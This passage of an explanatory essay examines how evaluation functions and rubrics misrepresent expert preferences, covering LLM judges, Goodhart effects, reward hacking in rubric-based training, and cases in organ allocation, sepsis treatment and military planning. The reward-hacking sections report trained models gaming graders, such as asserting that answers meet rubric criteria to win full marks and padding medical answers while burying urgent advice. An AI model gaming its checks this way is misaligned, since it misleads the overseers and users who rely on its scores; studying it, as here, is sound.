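In a study by Baig and colleagues, a language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, the rate was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

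The benchmark keeps only confident preferences in which the two scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose scores set the label, agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, they scored near chance here.

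Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5's accuracy on the other 74 pairs was 69%, much closer to the researchers' accuracy.

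Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences didn't reliably help. Some models inferred from the examples which techniques particular researchers liked, and then applied that as a rule of thumb.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is right, since researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might well change the labels. But other researchers matched the labels 77% of the time, which would not happen if the labels were only noise, so the proposals did differ in ways that researchers could detect and the models mostly missed.

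What they missed may not have been good judgement. The researchers came from two organisations and may share fashions as well as insight. They had six months to four years of experience in a field where it can take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. That is a poor environment for learning to judge, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A model that matched these labels perfectly would predict researchers' opinions well, which is useful, but it might not pick the research that turns out best.

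### What makes a judgement easy to hand over

Model judges do well when experts have already turned their judgement into questions that the model can answer from the text it is given, such as whether an answer recommends a double dose. If the model is instead asked whether a proposal is as good as the work of a full-time researcher, which is roughly what a score of 5 meant in TASTE, it has to supply the criteria and weights that the experts were supposed to contribute.

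In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) built files from the published work of four well-known experts, gave them to an AI agent, and had four models assess its answers with and without an answer key. On 20 questions with a key, all four models gave the agent full marks. Without a key, they compared 112 pairs of answers on which sounded more like the expert. Two preferred answers based on a stereotype of the expert, and the other two found no difference. Using several judges from different companies reveals such disagreement but does not show which judge is right.

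Agreement between experts also matters, and builders can measure it before they build anything. If two experts often disagree when they apply a written criterion to the same 100 scenarios, a model has no stable target to match. In Forum AI's results, political lean had both the lowest agreement between experts and the lowest F1 for the judge. But agreement isn't enough by itself. On the TASTE pairs, the researchers agreed reasonably well and the models saw the same general scoring guide, yet most of the models did no better than guessing.

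Some builders use a language model in place of people whose views nobody has collected. SEED-SET, a method from MIT for testing autonomous systems, searches for scenarios in which a system's decisions look good or bad by ethical standards. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* gives the example of a power grid that serves a rural community and a data centre. A plan that keeps costs low might leave poorer neighbourhoods with more power cuts. The researchers describe each group's preferences in a prompt, and the model compares pairs of scenarios on the group's behalf. Its choices guide the search for the next scenario to test.

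The researchers use a model because people get tired and inconsistent after hundreds of comparisons. In their tests, SEED-SET found more than twice as many of the best test cases as other methods did in the same time. Changing the stated preferences also changed the scenarios drastically, which shows that the model responds to its instructions. But the residents of a real town might have chosen differently, and a prompt of a few lines leaves the model to fill in most of their views. The researchers still have to run a study with real users. They could start by splitting a few hundred of the same comparisons among enough residents that nobody gets tired, then counting how often the model and the residents chose the same scenario.

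## How imperfectly captured preferences lead to bad decisions

An evaluation function can agree with experts on nearly every scenario and still lead a system to bad decisions. The system acts only on the scenarios with the highest scores, and an error in the function can give a bad scenario a high score.

### Five kinds of error

An evaluation function may lack a feature that matters. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia still gets full marks.

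An evaluation function may include the right features but give one of them the wrong weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, notes that a reminder to stay hydrated can score as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

Third, the function may have the wrong shape. The flood planners' function subtracts the same amount for every hour of blocked roads. If dialysis patients can wait one day but not two, it should subtract far more for the second day than for the first, and a linear penalty can't do that whatever its weight.

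The function may also allow a trade-off that the experts would have forbidden. In one emergency described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model's answer didn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters, but the rubric let it make up for that with easier points.

Finally, people may apply a scoring rule to cases it doesn't suit. Rewarding a definite figure is sensible if the evidence contains one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write a rubric for a question about how likely ivermectin is to prevent COVID-19, based on documents that reported no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer that the documents supply no figure scored 36.

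Errors in the weights have a limited effect on the score. Each criterion in the flood function runs from 0 to 1, so getting its weight wrong by 0.1 changes that criterion's contribution by at most 0.1. Leaving out a feature has no such limit on the harm it can cause. If the function omits hospitals, a plan that leaves one under water scores the same as an otherwise identical plan that keeps it dry.

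### Why choosing the top score enlarges error

Suppose that:

score = true value + error

If the true value and the error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the function is right on average about a randomly chosen option. But the system chooses the option with the highest score, and the table shows what happens on average when it does.

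| Options | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, because value and error vary equally and so contribute equally to a high score. More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the value's share of the total variance. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, that share would be a fifth, and the best of 1,000 options would score about 7.2 but have an expected true value of about 1.4.

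The same function overrates the best of 10 options by 1.1 and the best of 1,000 by 2.3. A test on random scenarios would find no tendency to overrate. Searching through more options still helps, since the chosen option keeps getting better, but its score overstates its value by more and more.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The encouraging results in that table depend on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. A very high score then has to come from a fairly good option with a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed errors, very large errors are still rare but much more common, and a single huge error becomes the most likely explanation for a huge score.

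Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, so that errors above 20 are an eighth as common as errors above 10. Options that score above 10 are then worth about 0.3 on average, and options that score above 100 are worth about 0.03. If the errors were normally distributed instead, options that score above 10 would be worth about 5 on average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of accepted options falls back to that of a random option as the minimum score for acceptance keeps rising. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure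 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Selection can even do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the true value's, the two can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They suggest that it can then be counter-productive to select less than this fraction of the options:

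√(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all options. At a correlation of 0.9, the system should keep roughly the top half of the options, and at 0.99 the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Forum AI's judge of news sources had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts, so under this rule it could discard only about the worst 14%. But the rule applies to power-law errors, and nobody has shown that the judge's errors follow a power law.

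It is not known how common such errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained on people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. However, the assumptions that errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value can both fail. AlphaEvolve's worthless polygon with a perfect score shows how a loophole can produce an enormous error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where large errors go with low true values. As the score rises in that case, the true value falls towards the bottom of its range, however heavy or light the error's tail is.

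A rubric's score can't exceed 1, so no single answer can have an unlimited error. But a bad answer can still get full marks.

### What happens to the features left out

The errors described so far came from chance. An optimiser can also create errors by reducing something the score omits to increase something it includes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality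 in the score.

With made-up starting values, the optimiser could take the system through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete score is a good guide, because revenue and engagement are low and take little attention to improve. After the midway point, each gain in the score is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to it. The damage stops at 14.1 in this example only because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention.

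Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a score that omits something of value can do unlimited damage. Their theorem assumes that more of each quantity is always better and always uses up resources, and that the optimiser keeps raising the score as far as possible. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted quantity can fall very low. Under these conditions, if the designers leave out any quantity, the optimiser eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

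The first of these conditions is common. It holds, for instance, if values and resource use add up across the quantities, each quantity's extra value per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the quantity grows, and the resources needed per unit never fall close to zero. The second condition fails if something outside the score protects the omitted quantity, such as a law that sets a minimum. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, while a program choosing between ten flood plans may never get past the midway point.

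### Training a language model against a rubric

When developers train a language model against a rubric, the training is the optimiser. The model writes several answers to each question, a model judge scores them with the usual weighted sum, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking occurs when this score rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or falls.

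In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate two causes of reward hacking. The judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or it may correctly apply criteria that are incomplete. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. Language models had generated most of the rubrics. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

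A panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted the judge's decision as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
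| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit the model was learning to earn was undeserved. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The share of wrong credits rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

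The model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it kept improving and reached about 0.32.

The panel is not a perfect standard. On about 3,200 criteria that medical experts had marked for other models' answers, the strong judge had a macro-F1 of 80.2, the panel members 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

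Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% were for meeting only part of a criterion. In the warfarin example, this would be giving full credit to an answer that says to skip the missed tablet but doesn't say to take tonight's as usual. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

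A model can also learn to write that its answers meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained it against the rubrics. One of its answers to a physics problem stated that it was at least 7,000 words long, covered the full derivation and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of the model's answers.

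When Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A different preparation largely avoided the problem. The small model wrote its own answers while the larger one, which could see the rubric, guided it word by word. After the same training against rubrics, regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

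### Gaps in the criteria

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare pairs of answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when given the medical rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without them.

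On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics rated the medical answers 1.07 points higher on completeness after training, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge therefore more than halved the loss, and much of the rest seems to come from the rubrics.

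Mahmoud and colleagues examined 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or that ruled something out. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

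A rubric can end up mostly rewarding what an answer includes, because an expert can list what a good answer should mention but not every way it could mislead. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on things to include.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so chance in the training may account for some of the differences. Even the judges without rubrics had instructions to score conciseness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. That preference is reasonable, but it counts against the kind of answer the training produced. Doctors have not compared these answers, and their verdict would be the more useful test.

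### Easy points for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum rather than the criteria. It scores medical answers on coverage, using HealthBench's criteria for each question, and on appropriateness, using the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training never used.

Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, against rubrics raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

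The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the rubric score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore gain about six points by swapping its key recommendation for a medical term. Anyone with a rubric and a judge can run this test in an afternoon without training a model.

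Protocol-level rubrics, the proposed remedy, group the criteria into two to five stages of care, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a stage's points only if it meets all of that stage's criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth a point each, three of them in the emergency stage. An answer that fails to send the patient to hospital but meets the other nine criteria scores 9 under a weighted sum and 7 under the grouped rubric. Each stage also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for instance, the answer would delay urgent care.

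The researchers compared this with other changes to the training:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped by stage | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

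Grouping helped, but changing the weights or the length of the answers didn't. Every method in the table still made the model's answers less appropriate than before training. Scores for the stages are still added together, so padding still earns points, and the answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. The strict all-or-nothing rule may not be essential, because a version with partial credit for each stage did about as well. None of the successful methods awards points for each criterion separately.

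The study's conclusion differs from that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who attributed the damage to gaps in the rubrics. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was clearly part of the problem. Gaps in the criteria could still explain some or all of the remaining two-thirds.

The damage also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. A medical model trained only to imitate example answers, without a rubric score, reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model. If good examples are available, imitating them may be a safer way to use the same expert knowledge, although this method did worse on some tests outside medicine.

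### Rubrics that reward invented certainty

The ivermectin question is one of 169 in *ImpossibleRubrics* that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. Qin and colleagues had eleven language models write rubrics for 150 of them. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to get the highest possible score. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one.

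This happened to 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. The newest and largest models generally wrote the safest rubrics. On 45 of the hardest questions, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on those questions, so the failures came from how the models wrote the rubrics.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because a language model also decided which answers were dishonest. When Qin and colleagues replaced that model and kept the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. They also told the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence. One model's failure rate on the hard questions fell from 67% to 49%, but the decreases for two others could be due to chance.

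An instruction is a weak remedy because whoever writes the rubric still has to imagine what could go wrong. In *Rubric Armor*, one model instead writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds before any training.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the first model only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that had them, the figure fell to 71.7%. Three small models trained with the repaired rubrics got the best results on 13 of 15 measures. Language models carried out every attack, repair and judgement, so the method can miss a defect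 that none of them detects.

### Rubric Dropout and when to stop

Training on imperfectly captured preferences often helps at first and does harm later, which is called over-optimisation. The chess program Crafty similarly got worse while its agreement with annotators kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked over-optimisation by having two judges grade a model every 20 training steps. On hard HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. The score from the cheaper judge, which also supplied the training rewards, kept rising to 72%.

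To fix this, they leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the score every time. An answer that is better in many ways still scores higher under most selections of criteria. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B at the peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

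| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the model still lost about 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without dropout. The gains on smaller models were similar but uneven, reaching 3 points in medicine. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than no remedy, perhaps because it focused training on criteria the model was learning to exploit.

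Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement in three different criteria and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which further improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

In medicine, the peaks were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout there. The training judge's score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. A strong judge can find the peak, but Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one.

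Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to measure because it uses only the trained model. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The higher this likelihood, the more the model has absorbed what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Stopping training at that point would avoid most of the damage from a weak judge, but it wouldn't fix gaps in the criteria, since the panel was applying the same rubrics.

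### When a rough proxy is still the better choice

Unaided experts would not necessarily choose better than an evaluation function. They make errors too, and an expert who picks the most promising of ten options will tend to overrate it for the same reason a function does.

A rough function can outperform a careful expert if it scores many more options. Suppose an expert's errors are half the size of the function's in the first table. If the expert has time to look at 10 options, the one they pick is worth about 1.4 on average. If the function scores 1,000 options, the one with the highest score is worth about 2.3 on average. The function would still have the advantage if its errors were four times as large as the expert's.

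This comparison assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the expert's ten options are no better on average than the function's thousand. But experts often think of good options first. If their options were 1 point better on average, the expert would pick one worth about 2.4, slightly better than the function's pick. If the function has a loophole that one option in a thousand exploits, a search through a thousand options will probably find it, while an expert considering ten will almost never encounter it.

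The best evidence for using rough proxies is that simple weighted sums predicted outcomes for patients and students better than professionals did. This evidence gives weaker support for using a proxy when an optimiser can search for high scores or people can change their behaviour to get them.

Rough rubrics can still help in training. *Rubric Armor* found that even unrepaired rubrics improved three small models on most measures. The model trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge kept three-quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench, although HealthBench also rewards answers mainly for what they include.

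Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which an incomplete score is sure to help. The score must include the quantities that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and the optimiser must take small steps and not waste resources. People must also be able to revise the score or switch the system off as circumstances change. In the recommendation example, the score should start with revenue and engagement quality. Once all four quantities reach 5, the designers need to change the score or stop optimising.

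## What happened in organ allocation, intensive care and military planning

Since March 2023 an evaluation function has ranked the patients waiting for lung transplants in the United States. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer gives each candidate a score out of 100, and the organisation that recovers the lungs has to offer them in order of score. Nobody could try the function on real patients first, so its builders relied on surveys, simulations and their own judgement.

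### How a committee weighted donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the US rules for sharing organs. Its old lung rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, partly by distance and blood type, and ranked people only within each class. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore lose to a much less urgent one 249 miles away. The network's lung committee removed this sudden step by replacing the classes with a weighted sum. Berliner had earlier removed the same kind of step from his backgammon program.

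To help set the weights, the committee invited doctors, patients and the public to compare criteria in pairs, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes each. About 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives.

The groups had some important disagreements. Staff of the organisations that recover organs gave the highest priority to candidates who had donated an organ, a criterion that every other group ranked last or second to last. Hospital professionals gave 56% of the weight to the risk of dying without a transplant and the rest to survival after one, while the general public gave the risk of dying 36%.

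The network also had researchers work out what weights the old rules implied. As with the flood plans, the weight on distance means little without the range of distances it covers. It was 81% when the range ran from a patient at the donor's hospital to one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic ranges it was far lower, though still the largest of the weights.

The survey informed the weights but didn't determine them. The committee had ten sets of weights simulated in two rounds, and researchers at MIT calculated how much each goal would gain as its weight rose. Raising the weight on priority for children above 30%, for example, brought them no further benefit. The committee also extended the measure of survival after a transplant from one year to five, partly because survey respondents had said one year was too short. The weights it chose match one of the last six sets simulated.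 The right-hand column shows a later change.

| Criterion | Points from 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.7 |
| Immune system that rejects many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
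| Past living donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor | 10 | 15 |

### The blood type error

Patients with type O blood can generally take lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every blood type can take type O lungs. The simulations predicted that the new score would give type O patients more transplants. Instead, their share of transplants fell in the score's first three months, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). More type O lungs went to patients with other blood types, and type O patients waited longer and were more urgent by the time they got a transplant.

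The network found the problem through routine monitoring, and people in the transplant community also raised it. It had not appeared in the simulation because simulated patients could receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so type O patients had no disadvantage.

The points themselves were also much smaller than the table suggests. The score turns difficulty in finding a match into points along a steep curve:

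points = 5 × (100^p − 1) / 99

Here p is the share of donors whose lungs the candidate can't accept. The score uses this curve for height and immune reactions, and the original points for blood type also fit it. A candidate who can't accept lungs from half of all donors gets 0.45 points, and type O patients got 0.455. No blood type rules out every donor, so nobody could earn even a tenth of the 5 points for blood type. Under the score's distance formula, being 45 nautical miles from the donor instead of 60 earned as many extra points as having type O blood instead of type A.

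On 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the score came into use, the network raised the points for type O to the full 5, for type B from 0.24 to 2.24, and for type A from 0.05 to 0.30. Type AB patients, who can accept lungs from donors of any blood type, still get no points. The correction changed three numbers and didn't require experts to rank any patients.

### When people stopped following the score

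A score can help patients only if people follow it. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the organ transplant network, documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of order. The rise correlated with the introduction of the score, which suggests but doesn't establish a connection.

In response, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure on 20 November 2025 to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% and shrink all the others in proportion, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The board expected shorter journeys to make the order easier to follow. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. A letter from the foundation (2026) cites modelling that predicted more deaths on the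 waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match.

The board also replaced the curve that converts distance into points, which could matter more than the new weight. Under the old formula, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points. That gap grew about sevenfold while the weight on distance rose by half, so comparing only the weights would understate the change.

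The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently. In comments submitted to OPTN in June 2026, an association of transplant coordinators welcomed the shorter journeys, but Vanderbilt Transplant Center said out-of-order transplants had already become less common without the change, because hospitals had responded to the scrutiny. OPTN is tracking deaths by age, height and blood type, which should show whether the committee was right.

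### Five years of benefit from a liver

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant in the UK introduced a score for allocating donor livers. The score is the estimated time a patient would live with a particular liver minus the estimated time they would live without it, and patients with the largest difference get priority. Both estimates come from statistical models fitted to data on past patients. Experts used their judgement mainly to choose the goal and features, and to decide to count only the first five years.

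Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a liver transplant and 30 with one, and a 60-year-old would live 1 year without one and 12 with one. The transplant would add 26 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older patient's. But if every survival estimate is capped at five years, the gains become 1 year and 4 years, and the older patient ranks first. Most people who receive a liver survive at least five years, so the score depends largely on how soon each patient would die without one.

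Arvind Narayanan and other computer scientists made this criticism in 2024, arguing that the time limit puts younger patients at a systematic disadvantage. Supporters of the scheme reply that fewer patients die while waiting and that long-term survival is harder to predict. Both sides may be right, since a scheme can prevent deaths on the waiting list and still give too little weight to the decades a young patient could gain. The US lung score also has a five-year limit, but it separately gives children about 19 points, which a 25-year-old does not receive.

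### Rewards for treating sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in the records of past intensive-care patients.

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a system called the AI Clinician in 2018. They rewarded it only for patient survival, which takes almost no expert judgement to define, but one outcome then had to provide the feedback for every dose a patient received. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

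A year earlier, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues had added intermediate rewards based on clinical knowledge. Their system also gained points when a patient's lactate fell (high lactate is a warning sign in sepsis) or when the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, improved. It rarely recommended vasopressors.

The reward may have contributed to that. The SOFA score treats the use of vasopressors as a sign of failing circulation, so starting one can make the score worse even if it helps the patient. A reward based on the score can therefore penalize treatment, even though the score is a sensible measure of illness. However, the two systems also described patients differently and used different learning methods, so their rewards may not explain why their advice differed.

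Omer Gottesman and colleagues set out more general problems in guidelines published in 2019. Doctors tend to give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, often for reasons that aren't in the records, so a good treatment can look harmful. It is also hard to tell from old records how well a new policy would have worked, because only patients who happened to receive the treatment it recommends provide direct evidence. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about 1 patient in 1,000 will have received the recommended dose ten times in a row, or about 17 patients in a database of 17,000.

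Both groups tested their systems only on stored records and did not use them to treat patients. Their estimates of lives saved are therefore a reason to run a trial, but they are not evidence that either reward function is safe to follow.

### CADET and the staff officers

US Army staff officers turn a commander's rough idea for an operation into a detailed schedule, which typically takes a small team several hours. CADET, a program developed from 1996, does this in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Its builders interviewed experienced planners and wrote their knowledge into rules (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*). Given 2 to 20 main tasks, CADET adds as many as 500 supporting actions, along with likely enemy reactions and responses to them.

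When CADET finds a conflict, such as a unit without enough supplies, it finishes the plan and highlights the problem for a person. Its builders chose this because planners often knew a way round the problem or were willing to accept the risk. CADET has no overall evaluation function and doesn't search for the best plan, so there is no optimiser to exploit loopholes in the experts' rules.

The experts' knowledge still needed correction. Experts predicted that commanders would use drones mainly to check what they already knew or suspected. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) found in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that this reflected a prejudice among older officers, while younger ones used drones as a main source of intelligence. The builders also adjusted a published formula for battle losses until its results matched the expectations of panels of officers. This made the estimates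 more credible to users, but not necessarily more accurate.

Kott and colleagues then took five scenarios from Army exercises and compared CADET's plans with those made by staff officers. A retired officer first edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting 2–3% of the entries. The researchers also made copies in which the computer's plans looked handmade and the officers' plans looked computer-made. Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them still serving, each graded four plans from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

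CADET's plans received an average grade of 4.2, and the officers' plans 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of work, while each of the officers' plans took an estimated 16. The time saving is clearly large, but it is less certain that the plans were equally good. There were only about 18 gradings on each side and the grades varied widely, so a true difference of a full point could easily have gone undetected. Some judges also disliked how detailed CADET's plans were, apparently because they assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them.

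In a second test, one team of eight officers planned with CADET and other software while another team planned by hand. The plans were again similar in quality, and the team using software was much faster. Both tests compared plans only on paper, so neither shows which plans would have worked in battle. Several military laboratories and research programmes used CADET, but Kott and colleagues report no use in the field.

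### Models of national leaders

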